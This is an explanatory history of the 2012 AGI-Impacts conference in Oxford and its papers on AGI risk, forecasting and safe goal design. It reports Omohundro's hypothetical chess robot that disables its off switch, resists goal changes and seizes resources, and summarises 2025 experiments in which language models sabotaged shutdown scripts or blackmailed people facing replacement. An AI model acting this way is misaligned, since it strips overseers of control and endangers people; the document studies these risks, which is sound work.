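# AGI-Impacts 2012: the Oxford meeting of AGI builders and existential-risk researchers

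## Who met in Oxford in December 2012, and why

AGI-Impacts was a conference on the risks and wider effects of artificial general intelligence, held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. It ran jointly with AGI-12, the fifth annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which met at the college from 8 to 11 December. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hosted both. Bostrom and his colleague Vincent C. Müller, also a philosopher, were the academic organisers of AGI-Impacts. The joint event brought together engineers and theorists trying to build machines with general intelligence and researchers studying whether such machines might end humanity.

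### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the wide range of tasks humans can. AGI researchers contrast it with "narrow AI", which does one kind of task, such as recognising faces. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, define a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. They suggest that one might come about if people can build a machine of roughly human ability, because that machine could build a cleverer one, and so on. This process is called an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would speed up or stall depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

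An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. A future in which people survive but have permanently lost all power over their own fate would also count.

Much of the theory at both conferences treats an AI as an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome or history a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible. Because actions rarely have certain results, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. This is the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), where *o* runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose the utility of a delivery program is the number of parcels that arrive on time. One route delivers 90 for certain. Another delivers 100 with probability 0.8 and 40 with probability 0.2, which comes to 88. The program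 takes the first route, even if it crosses somebody's flower beds, because its utility function counts only parcels delivered on time.

### The two communities

The AGI conferences had met every year since 2008. Ben Goertzel, who founded the series and chaired the AGI company Novamente, also chaired AGI-12. In their description of the event, PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)* (2012), the organisers wrote that AI began as an attempt to build "thinking machines". They said the task proved difficult, so most researchers worked on narrow problems for decades, but more and more of them now thought a return to the original goal both necessary and feasible. Müller and Bostrom, however, call the people who pursue general AI directly a small minority. In *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (2014), his editorial to the volume of AGI-Impacts papers, Müller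 also attributes to the AGI community the bold view that existing approaches are in principle enough to reach human-level intelligence in the foreseeable future.

The series had included work on AI risk from the start. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", an early paper on how advanced AI might go wrong, appeared in the proceedings of the first conference, and "Learning What to Value" (Dewey, 2011) cited it at the fourth.

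FHI came to AI from a different direction. Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study big-picture questions about human civilisation, and for the first few years much of its work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg was one of FHI's researchers, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. He writes that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and that its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

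The Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011 came between those steps, and Sandberg describes it as FHI's first conference explicitly about AI. Attendees received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*, and Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind gave a talk. But the subject had only partly shifted to AI. FHI's notice, *Winter Intelligence Conference 2011* (2011), presented the long weekend as a bridge between philosophy, cognitive science and machine intelligence, and one of its questions was what holds our experiences together.

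### Earlier contact and the "Scary Idea"

Some of the builders already knew the risk researchers well, mainly through the Singularity Institute in Berkeley, California, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. By its own account, the institute had argued since 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. In 2008 the institute and Novamente provided seed money for OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, and Goertzel took the title of the institute's director of research. The institute later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

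In October 2010 Goertzel set out the disagreement in an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published. Readers of Goertzel's blog had been writing to say they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody. Goertzel described the Scary Idea as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". Goertzel wrote that anyone who accepted this claim should stop building AGI and stop publishing theory about how to build it.

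Goertzel's main objection was that nobody had given a clear logical argument for the idea. He therefore put one together from what the institute's supporters had written, and it had four premises:

- A mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into something with little respect for them.
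- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it rapidly improves itself far beyond human intelligence, is fairly likely, and people could hardly stop it.
- A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably friendly will very probably produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible and the other three much less so. He argued that human values had changed many times and seemed robust, and that progress toward a machine capable of a hard takeoff would probably be gradual. He wrote that showing that something frightening is possible is "a very different thing from having an argument that it's likely".

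Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a physical machine depends on our current physics, which may change. It also needs a mathematically exact goal, and nobody knew how to express "safety" as one. He suspected that a mind running on realistic computing power would always be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building early, limited systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics along with their cognition, and deciding about superhuman AI once there was a theory grounded in experiment. He acknowledged that the institute's supporters could reply that the experiment itself would be dangerous if a hard takeoff can start from one of the early systems. The dispute therefore depended largely on how much warning those systems would give.

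The objection is to the words "highly likely". In the same essay, Goertzel accepted the weaker claim that AGI could in the worst case wipe out humanity. That claim is reason enough to hold a conference on the risks of AGI, which helps explain how Goertzel could reject the Scary Idea in 2010 and share a venue with people worried about AGI two years later.

The argument continued at the fourth AGI conference, AGI-11, in Mountain View, California. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) lists an afternoon workshop on the "Ethics of Advanced AGI", with an introduction by Goertzel. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute asked whether whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, could help people build safe AGI. Her colleague Carl Shulman proposed giving machines risk-averse preferences. MIRI (2014) later released both talks as joint work by Salamon and Shulman. Among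 the AGI builders, Itamar Arel, who would sit on the organising committee of AGI-12, spoke about the risk that learning from rewards might produce an adversarial AGI, and Goertzel and Joel Pitt offered nine ways to bias open-source AGI toward friendliness.

The main programme of AGI-11 also covered safety. The posters included Dewey's paper and *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, who had also presented it at FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference. The proceedings, listed in dblp's *AGI 2011* (2011), open with two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents that can rewrite their own code or tamper with their own observations. In January 2012 the Singularity Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, began a written exchange with Goertzel. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with points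 on which they agree, including that humanity is on a risky course in any case.

### How the joint meeting came about

Müller writes that the AGI community initiated the connection with AGI-Impacts, and he thanks it for its openness to questions of security, but he does not say who made the approach or when. The plan was public by 27 June 2012, when Furlan (2012), in *CFP*, posted Goertzel's call for papers for AGI-12. AGI-12 would be the first AGI conference in Britain, in the centenary year of Alan Turing's birth. Six people from FHI, including Bostrom, Müller and Sandberg, formed the local organising committee. Anyone who registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free.

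Accounts differ on how AGI-Impacts was related to AGI-12. FHI described AGI-Impacts as the first conference on its subject. The Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) described it as the second part of AGI-12, and the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) described it as a special track of AGI-12.

FHI ran the event through its Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology. Müller credits Armstrong, Sandberg and Toby Ord with academic support, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with the practical organisation, helped by Alexandre Erler, Dewey and others. Sources differ on the sponsors. Müller thanks the European Network for Cognitive Systems, Interaction and Robotics and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. The earlier listing, PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* (2012), instead gives AISB (a British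 society for AI research) and AGI. Müller's version is probably more reliable on who paid, because he wrote after the event and was thanking people for their support.

The call for papers went to the AGI community's own mailing list as the Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Its questions were these:

- How can we best predict the impact of future intelligent and superintelligent machines?
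- How can computer science, mathematics and philosophy together help to estimate it?
- What will the impacts of AGI on the world be?
- Which directions of research deserve more exploration, and which should researchers play down or avoid?
- How can a field without experiments keep to scientific rigour?
- What are the best ideas for making advanced AI both safe and predictable?
- Can we found a rigorous study of realistic control methods that lead to usable security protocols?

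The fourth question, addressed to the builders, was a milder version of the demand that had provoked Goertzel's essay. The fifth contained an admission of a weakness that Goertzel wanted to fix by building things.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28%) after double-blind review. The papers leaned so heavily toward risks that Müller dropped "impacts" from the title of the journal volume, which appeared in 2014. The volume contains eight of the accepted papers and Omohundro's keynote, but not the other three papers or the second keynote.

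Sources disagree on attendance. Müller's editorial lists "ca. 150" participants at the main AGI meeting, the vast majority of whom also went to AGI-Impacts. Müller and Bostrom, who polled the participants shortly afterwards, count 111 people across the two conferences, including seven who attended only AGI-Impacts. Neither source explains the difference. The poll went out by individual e-mail, so 111 may be the number of people with an address on file, but this is a guess. By either count, most of the audience for the talks on risk had come for AGI-12.

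### The programme

In its schedule for AGI-12, PhilEvents also marks the two sessions of AGI-Impacts, and it shows how one audience could attend both.

| Day | AGI-12 | AGI-Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 8 December | Four keynotes; two sessions on cognitive architectures (overall designs for a mind) | – |
| Sunday 9 December | Four sessions, from mathematical theories of intelligence to conceptual issues | – |
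| Monday 10 December | Morning tutorials, one with the philosopher Aaron Sloman | First session, from 1:45 |
| Tuesday 11 December | Morning session on neuroscience; discussion of a common roadmap to AGI | Second session, from 1:30 |

On the last two days, AGI-12 met in the mornings and AGI-Impacts in the afternoons. Some announcements, such as Logic List's *AGI-12 / AGI-Impact* (2012), give 7 December as the first day, but the schedule lists nothing before the 8th.

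The AGI-12 keynotes began with Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist from the University of Sussex, on creativity. Next on the schedule were David Hanson, the founder of Hanson Robotics, and Angelo Cangelosi, who studied how robots might develop as children do. Bostrom's talk, "The Superintelligence Control Problem", was scheduled after lunch on the first day of the AGI builders' own conference. Müller's later list of speakers includes Boden, Bostrom and Cangelosi but not David Hanson, and Müller does not say whether Hanson's talk took place. The keynote speakers at AGI-Impacts were Bruce Schneier, an expert on computer security, and Omohundro. In November, Sandberg (2012), in *Volunteers for AGI12?*, had also promised papers by Shulman, Armstrong, the economist Robin Hanson and himself.

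AGI-12 itself also included papers by safety researchers. Dewey had one on the mathematics of decisions in the session on formal tools. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had two: "Decision Support for Safe AI Design" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", which won a prize from the Singularity Institute. All three papers are in the AGI-12 proceedings, edited by Joscha Bach, Goertzel and Matthew Iklé and catalogued in dblp's *AGI 2012* (2012), so the 2014 journal volume contains only part of the safety work that participants heard.

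Their discussions of it are harder to reconstruct. Each session of contributed papers at AGI-12 was to end with a long panel discussion among the speakers, but according to *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, the first recordings FHI released were of five talks from AGI-Impacts, by Armstrong, Omohundro, Sandberg, Shulman and Miles Brundage. Müller adds video interviews with Boden, Schneier and Sloman.

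## The case for risk, and how far AI can be predicted

The abstract of Omohundro's keynote at AGI-Impacts, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2012), uses a chess-playing robot to argue that a machine with too simple a goal will protect itself, gather resources and improve itself, even if nobody built those tendencies in. The resulting paper, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), is the first in the journal volume. In February 2013, Omohundro posted long excerpts from a draft, including *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*.

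### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro begins with the pressure to automate decisions. People are too slow to trade shares in milliseconds or respond to incoming missiles, and a firm can copy an automated business far more cheaply than one that needs staff. Computing power was also growing exponentially. He therefore expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so".

He then argues that designers will make these systems maximise expected utility. His example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, and many of the incoming rockets are cheap, inaccurate and likely to land in a field. If a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage, the expected damage is $20,000. Intercepting it costs $100,000, so the system should let it fall. To make thousands of such choices consistently, a designer needs one scale for all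 outcomes, which a utility function provides.

For a system that receives an input *S* and takes an action *A* at each of *N* time steps, the rule is to pick the action that maximises

Σ U(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ) · P(*S*₁, …, *S*ₙ | *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ), with *n* = *N*,

where the sum runs over all the inputs still to come and the system will choose its later actions by the same rule. Computing this takes roughly *N* · *s*ᴺ · *a*ᴺ operations if there are *s* possible inputs and *a* possible actions. With ten of each and ten time steps, that is 10²¹ operations, or some 30,000 years at a billion a second. Real systems have to approximate, but Omohundro holds that a powerful enough approximation leads to the same behaviour.

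He calls that behaviour "drives". Others call them instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with almost any final goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he derives the drives for a robot whose utility function counts only games of chess won against good players.

Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and puts the chance that its owner will unplug it tomorrow at 10%. Doing nothing is then worth 9,000 expected wins. Disabling the off switch takes time in which the robot could have won 50 games, but it removes the danger, so it is worth 9,950 and the robot does it. If the owner keeps trying to unplug it, killing the owner may score higher still, because the utility function doesn't penalize murder.

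The same calculation leads the robot to protect its goal. If it were changed to play checkers as well, it would win fewer games of chess, and it judges the change by its current utility function, so it resists. It would win more games with more computing power or with money for chess books and tutors, so breaking into computers and robbing banks can score well. Improving its search algorithms can also score well, as can eventually redesigning itself completely. Omohundro concludes that the robot "would behave like a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess" unless its designers add terms for other people's interests to its utility function. He also wants laws and enforcement for machines, like those that restrain human sociopaths.

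Ordinary chess programs do none of this, although they also maximise a score. They can only choose moves, and their model of the world doesn't include an owner or a plug. The argument therefore applies only to a system that can plan about the world outside the game. Omohundro expects weaker systems to develop this ability gradually, since they too would gain from more resources, but a program that can only output chess moves has no way to start.

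### Would advanced AI be such an agent?

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examine the argument most carefully, in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, from the same journal volume. They separate a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, from a strong claim, that it very probably would. They think the weak claim is nearly certain. Only unusual goals are exceptions, and Omohundro accepts that there are some: *The basic AI drives in one sentence* (2016) mentions the goal of turning oneself off.

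The strong claim depends on advanced AI becoming a utility maximiser, and this is the weakest part of the case. Omohundro relies on a result from economics that others can exploit an agent whose choices fit no utility function. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will keep paying a penny for each swap, without end. Omohundro infers that an AI will redesign itself to avoid such losses.

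Armstrong and colleagues give several reasons why an AI might not turn itself into a fully rational utility maximiser. Full rationality takes too much computation, so the AI would get only part of the benefit. A maximiser also sacrifices everything its utility function leaves out, and an AI with a limited understanding of its own values might judge the change too dangerous. Humans are inconsistent too, yet they seldom lose money repeatedly in the same way, so the pressure to change may be weak unless competitors are looking for weaknesses. Many people do not try to become more rational or more powerful, and anyone who claims that most AIs would do so has to explain why they would differ from these people.

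Calling an AI a "utility maximiser" also doesn't by itself help predict what it will do, because any sequence of choices maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough. The frightening predictions depend on the agent having a simple function and maximising it regardless of everything else. Armstrong and colleagues assume that AIs would have such functions, which they find plausible because human morality is hard to encode and most proposed goals for AI are simple. Müller doubts that a superintelligence must even have goals, and at AGI-12 Hibbard responded to the idea of AI drives with a design meant to avoid them.

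Experiments on language models now bear on the weak claim. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models maths problems and warned them that a script was about to shut down their computer. Some of OpenAI's models disabled the script to finish the problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test in 2025 and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown clear priority, which suggests that confusion about the task caused much of it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models in charge of e-mail at fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goal. The situations in these experiments were artificial and left the models few other options.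 The results show that systems can behave as Omohundro described even if nobody wrote a utility function for them, but not that most advanced AI will.

### The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy

Omohundro's remedy is named after the way builders made stone arches. An arch is stable only once it is finished, so builders laid the stones over a wooden form and then removed the form. Omohundro wants limited AI systems to serve as the wooden form.

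Engineers would first write a formal model of the hardware and the programming environment. Within that model they would prove that the system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these limits. People would then use these restricted systems to model human values and to write safety proofs for stronger, less restricted successors, repeating the process with each generation.

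Omohundro wants both a proof that the system will stay within its limits and a utility function that rewards it for doing so, because he thinks neither is enough alone. A proof depends on its model being accurate, and a system that gains by breaking its limits will look for places where the model is wrong. The same problem arises in cryptography, where researchers had recently shown that one virtual machine could steal a secret key from another on the same computer by observing traces in a shared memory cache. Rewarding the system for staying within its limits is not enough either, because it may understand those limits differently from its designers.

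Omohundro's strategy partly answers Ben Goertzel's 2010 objection that nobody could define "safety" exactly. His first proofs do not need that definition, since an engineer can write down a condition such as "uses only this hardware". He concedes that proofs about a physical machine can only bound the probability of failure, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. But Goertzel's objection still applies at the later stages, when somebody has to state what a powerful successor with access to the world must never do. Omohundro expects that intelligent systems will have to help with this, so the strategy depends on early systems being both weak enough to constrain and clever enough to be useful.

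Harmful systems built by other people are a further difficulty. Omohundro lists seven kinds, from "sloppy" ones, which designers meant to be safe, to "sadoprolific" ones, which gain utility by creating other systems and thwarting their goals. A small change to the utility function might be enough to turn a safe design into a harmful one. Harmful systems do not have to obey safety limits, so safe ones would need more resources to keep up. Omohundro compares the danger to a forest fire, which is easy to stop early and very hard to stop late. Detecting harmful systems early might require widespread surveillance. He also passes on Bostrom's suggestion for bargaining with a system whose only goal is destruction. The two sides would merge into a new agent that serves the other side's goals inside a protected zone and destroys things outside it. Omohundro thinks the transition would be very dangerous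 for both sides.

### Müller's 3% argument

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller argues that when human extinction is at stake, even a small possibility, "say, 3%", is enough to motivate research into the risk. If the plane you were about to board had a 3% chance of crashing, you would not get on. He adds that most scientific or philosophical research has much less to gain.

Müller uses 3% as an illustration, not an estimate. An airline can calculate its crash rate from past flights, but there is no record of past superintelligences. Getting off the plane also removes the passenger's risk completely, whereas research helps only if it makes disaster less likely. Even a reduction from 3% to 2.99% would mean 700,000 fewer deaths on average among the seven billion people alive in 2012, which would easily justify a few research posts. But the argument assumes that research can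 reduce the risk before anybody knows what the machines will look like. Taken literally, the analogy also supports not building them at all, which is a much stronger conclusion than the one Müller draws.

### Testing famous predictions

If 3% is only an illustration, could anyone do better? Armstrong and colleagues tried to work out which statements about future AI deserve belief. They count any claim that could turn out false as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types:

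- Dates and outcomes, such as "an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000".
- Scenarios, which state what will follow if certain conditions hold.
- Plans, which state that a certain method will achieve a certain goal.
- General claims about AI or its problems, such as Omohundro's claim about drives.

They also sort predictions by method: causal models, trends without a known cause, comparison with a group of similar cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, and the judgement of experts or non-experts.

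Armstrong and colleagues test a prediction by first finding the part that could be false. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, makes AI impossible. They reduce this to the more useful claim that "self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI". They then look for hidden assumptions. For a trend, they imagine that history had gone slightly differently and check whether the trend would still hold. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test fairly well.

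The rest usually depends on somebody's judgement. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, but predicting when AI will arrive offers neither repetition nor quick feedback. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", which needs only enough work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People can estimate how long grind will take. To illustrate insight, they used the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century without settling it, and asked in 2014 how one would predict when somebody would succeed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk given earlier in 2012, Armstrong (2012) complained that many forecasters extrapolate computer power, which is grind, and skip the question of how to get from a fast computer to AGI.

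They applied these methods to five cases. The first was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed that ten men spend two months making significant progress on machines that use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Their plan was detailed and sensible, and Armstrong and colleagues think it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available. But it was badly wrong, partly because familiar words for mental abilities made those abilities seem simpler than they are.

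In "Alchemy and AI" (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that early successes in AI would give way to unexpected difficulties, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He had no expertise in AI and ridiculed people who did, so they had good reason to ignore him. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless judge that he was often right, and for the right reasons, but that he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limit.

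John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) is harder to treat as a forecast because it sets no limit on what a program could do. Searle imagines himself in a room, following written rules to produce perfect replies in Chinese without understanding a word, and concludes that a program would not understand either. Armstrong and colleagues therefore drew predictions from the intuitions behind the argument. They credited him with seeing that the symbol-manipulating programs of his time lacked real understanding, and that philosophical progress on this point might help designers. They left open a third prediction, that projects using brain-like components would do better than ones that copy the mind's functions in software. Software on ordinary chips has since gone much further than brain-like projects, which counts against this prediction.

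Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made so many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that Armstrong and colleagues could count how many came true. They split the predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge these in random order, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false"; the rest were unclassifiable. They find 42% impressive for such specific claims, though they admit that it is hard to tell in hindsight how surprising a prediction was. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues therefore trust his model of exponential growth in computing more than his judgement. They reject his broader law of accelerating change in evolution and technology, because small changes in history would have broken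 it.

The fifth case was the 2008 paper on AI drives by Omohundro, one of the conference's two keynote speakers. The case study concludes that his thesis works better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must. It also compares the thesis to supply and demand curves in economics, which describe simplified people but still help explain real markets. A designer can use Omohundro's agent in the same way, by explaining how a particular AI would differ from it. In his talk, Armstrong concluded from this that AGI programmers should be able to convince moderate sceptics that their design is safe.

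Another of their arguments for the thesis is weaker. They write that critics had often proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and that the thesis's proponents had found a flaw in every one. But the three authors cite no independent assessment of who was right, and all of them worked at FHI or the Singularity Institute, where the danger was a main subject of research.

Müller summarises the paper as showing that the five predictions were poor, especially the optimistic ones. His summary is harsher than the paper itself, which praises Dreyfus, is fairly favourable to Kurzweil and accepts the weak form of Omohundro's claim.

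### The 2012 study and its spreadsheet error

The paper on the five cases also summarises an earlier study of when people expect human-level AI, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions that the Singularity Institute had gathered, and Armstrong assigned a single median date to each of the 95 that gave a timeline. The dates varied enormously. Over a third lay 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and they reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

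That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. Its "expert authority" column was one of eight that recorded how a person had reached a prediction. It left out AI researchers who gave an argument and could include laymen who relied on experts. The column had 62 entries, the same as the number of "experts" in the study, and some people, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed that the error came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The 2014 paper repeats the error, with standard deviations of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

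In a note added to the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter, MIRI says that the study's findings "are based on a dataset error". This is too sweeping. Sotala points out that experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the research on expertise still gave reasons to expect poor forecasts. The data don't support the joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. AI Impacts (2015), a project that studies AI forecasts, found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

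Forecasters from different fields do make different predictions. The table combines Armstrong's new analysis, which Grace published, with the median dates AI Impacts calculated for predictions made since 2000.

| Forecasters | Expecting AI in 10–25 years | Expecting AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
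| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The median date AGI researchers gave for AI was 18 years earlier than the median for other AI researchers, though the two medians rest on only 13 and 16 people respectively. The difference matters for this conference because most of the audience came from the AGI community. People may work on AGI because they think it is near, or working on it may lead them to think so, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. In 2012, Armstrong advised widening every estimate in both directions. His own 80% range was roughly 5 to 100 years.

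### Ted Goertzel on narrow and general AI

Ted Goertzel, a sociologist and Ben Goertzel's father, looked for the path to general AI in existing applications. His abstract, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, lists six: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance and medicine. He concluded that programmers who wanted software to act independently in complex environments would have to combine narrow AI with "strong AI", by which he meant more general intelligence, not machine consciousness. He thought it was a good time to try because computer power was growing, more data was available and intelligence was better understood. Müller gives the period as at least the next decade, and more likely the next 25 years.

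The broad direction was right. Large language models can write programs, answer medical questions and operate other software, and developers now adapt one general model to many jobs that once needed separate systems. More computing power and data were central to this, as Goertzel expected. His third condition looks less important, because developers obtained these abilities by training very large networks that they still only partly understand. Pacemakers and self-driving cars still rely on purpose-built systems. Six hand-picked applications could suggest that narrow tools would need more general abilities, but they could not show which technique would supply them.

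### Trust and the suffering of software

Bruce Schneier's keynote approached safety from the perspective of computer security. According to Müller, Schneier presented the theory of his book *Liars and Outliers* (2012), which holds that security must become a broader discipline of establishing and maintaining trust, and that many parties, including states, undermine this trust. Omohundro's plan also needs such trust, because a proof that one program is safe does not protect anyone if the operator runs a different program.

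In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg asked what people might owe to machines that emulate whole brains. Researchers would probably start with animals, and nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could suffer. Sandberg proposes a principle of analogy for deciding how to treat it. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he writes that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail.

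Human emulations raise harder cases, since an early one might have the equivalent of a severe mental illness. In a passage quoted by BioEdge, Sandberg argues that if doctors may not end the life of a human patient in that condition, operators may not switch off the emulation either. The operators could end up maintaining many such "patients" at great expense, with no realistic hope of a cure.

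## Proposals for AI with safe goals

If Omohundro is right that a simple goal can make a capable machine dangerous, designers need a better goal and a way to make the machine keep it. The Singularity Institute offered a $1,000 Turing Prize for the best paper at either conference on safe architectures or goals for AGI, and gave it to Bill Hibbard at the event. Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, quotes Hibbard as saying that he was not trying to create AI, which he expected IBM, Google or another large organisation to do. He compared his work to studying climate change, another unintended consequence of things people want.

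### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* starts from the problem that a powerful AI is not safe until it has learned what people value, but only a powerful AI can learn this accurately. Psychological research suggests that people cannot write their values down accurately, but software might learn them from people instead. Hibbard compares this with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language did better than programs that followed linguists' rules.

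Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents. A learning agent builds a model of the world, including what each person values, and does nothing except report it. An acting agent then takes its utility function from that model.

The learning agent is a variation on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a possible explanation of its surroundings. It gives a program of |*q*| bits an initial weight of 2^(−|*q*|), so shorter programs count for more, and drops the programs that conflict with its observations. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs that remain. No computer can carry out this calculation in full. Hibbard replaces the whole collection with one program, the *q* that gives the highest value of

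P(*h* | *q*) · 4^(−|*q*|),

or argmax P(*h* | *q*) · 4^(−|*q*|) for short. Here *h* is the history of actions and observations so far, and P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions. The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, and the factor of 4 keeps the initial probabilities of all programs from adding up to more than 1.

In Hibbard's example, an agent takes the actions *a*, *a* and *b* and observes 1, 0 and 1. One program produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does, so it would produce this history with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. Hibbard gives no program lengths, so those in this table are invented. The rival program lists the three observations.

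| Program | Length (invented) | Probability of the history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 1 with probability 0.8 | 5 bits | 0.128 | 0.128 × 4⁻⁵ = 0.000125 |
| Lists 1, 0, 1 | 8 bits | 1 | 1 × 4⁻⁸ = 0.000015 |

The list fits perfectly but scores lower than the shorter program, because its three extra bits divide its score by 64. This penalty for length also limits the search. Any program longer than eight bits must score less than the list, however well it fits, so the agent needs to test only the 510 programs of one to eight bits. Hibbard uses this argument to prove that a computer can always find the best model in finite time. But the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit, and a record of the real world would run to billions of bits. The method therefore works only in principle, and Hibbard left others to find a practical version.

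Hibbard also proved that the learning agent has no reason to do anything except report the best model, because its score depends on a history that is already over and it makes no predictions about what its report will cause. However, the history has to include actions, or the model will miss their effects. In his plan, those actions come from many "surrogate" AIs, all safe and about as capable as a human, which act in the world and talk with people while the learning agent watches. His proof does not cover the surrogates. The plan assumes that many safe human-level AIs already exist, and building them is a large part of the original problem.

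### Whose values the agent serves

The acting agent starts with a list of everyone alive when it takes over. It uses a model of each person to score each possible future between 0 and 1. People who can't describe their values in general may still be able to judge a particular case.

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent scores life in 2050, for example, by having a model of each present-day person explore an interactive simulation of that future and score it. He does not use models of people as they would be in 2050, because that would reward the agent for changing people until they were easy to please. He also fixes the list of people, since the agent could otherwise raise the score by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

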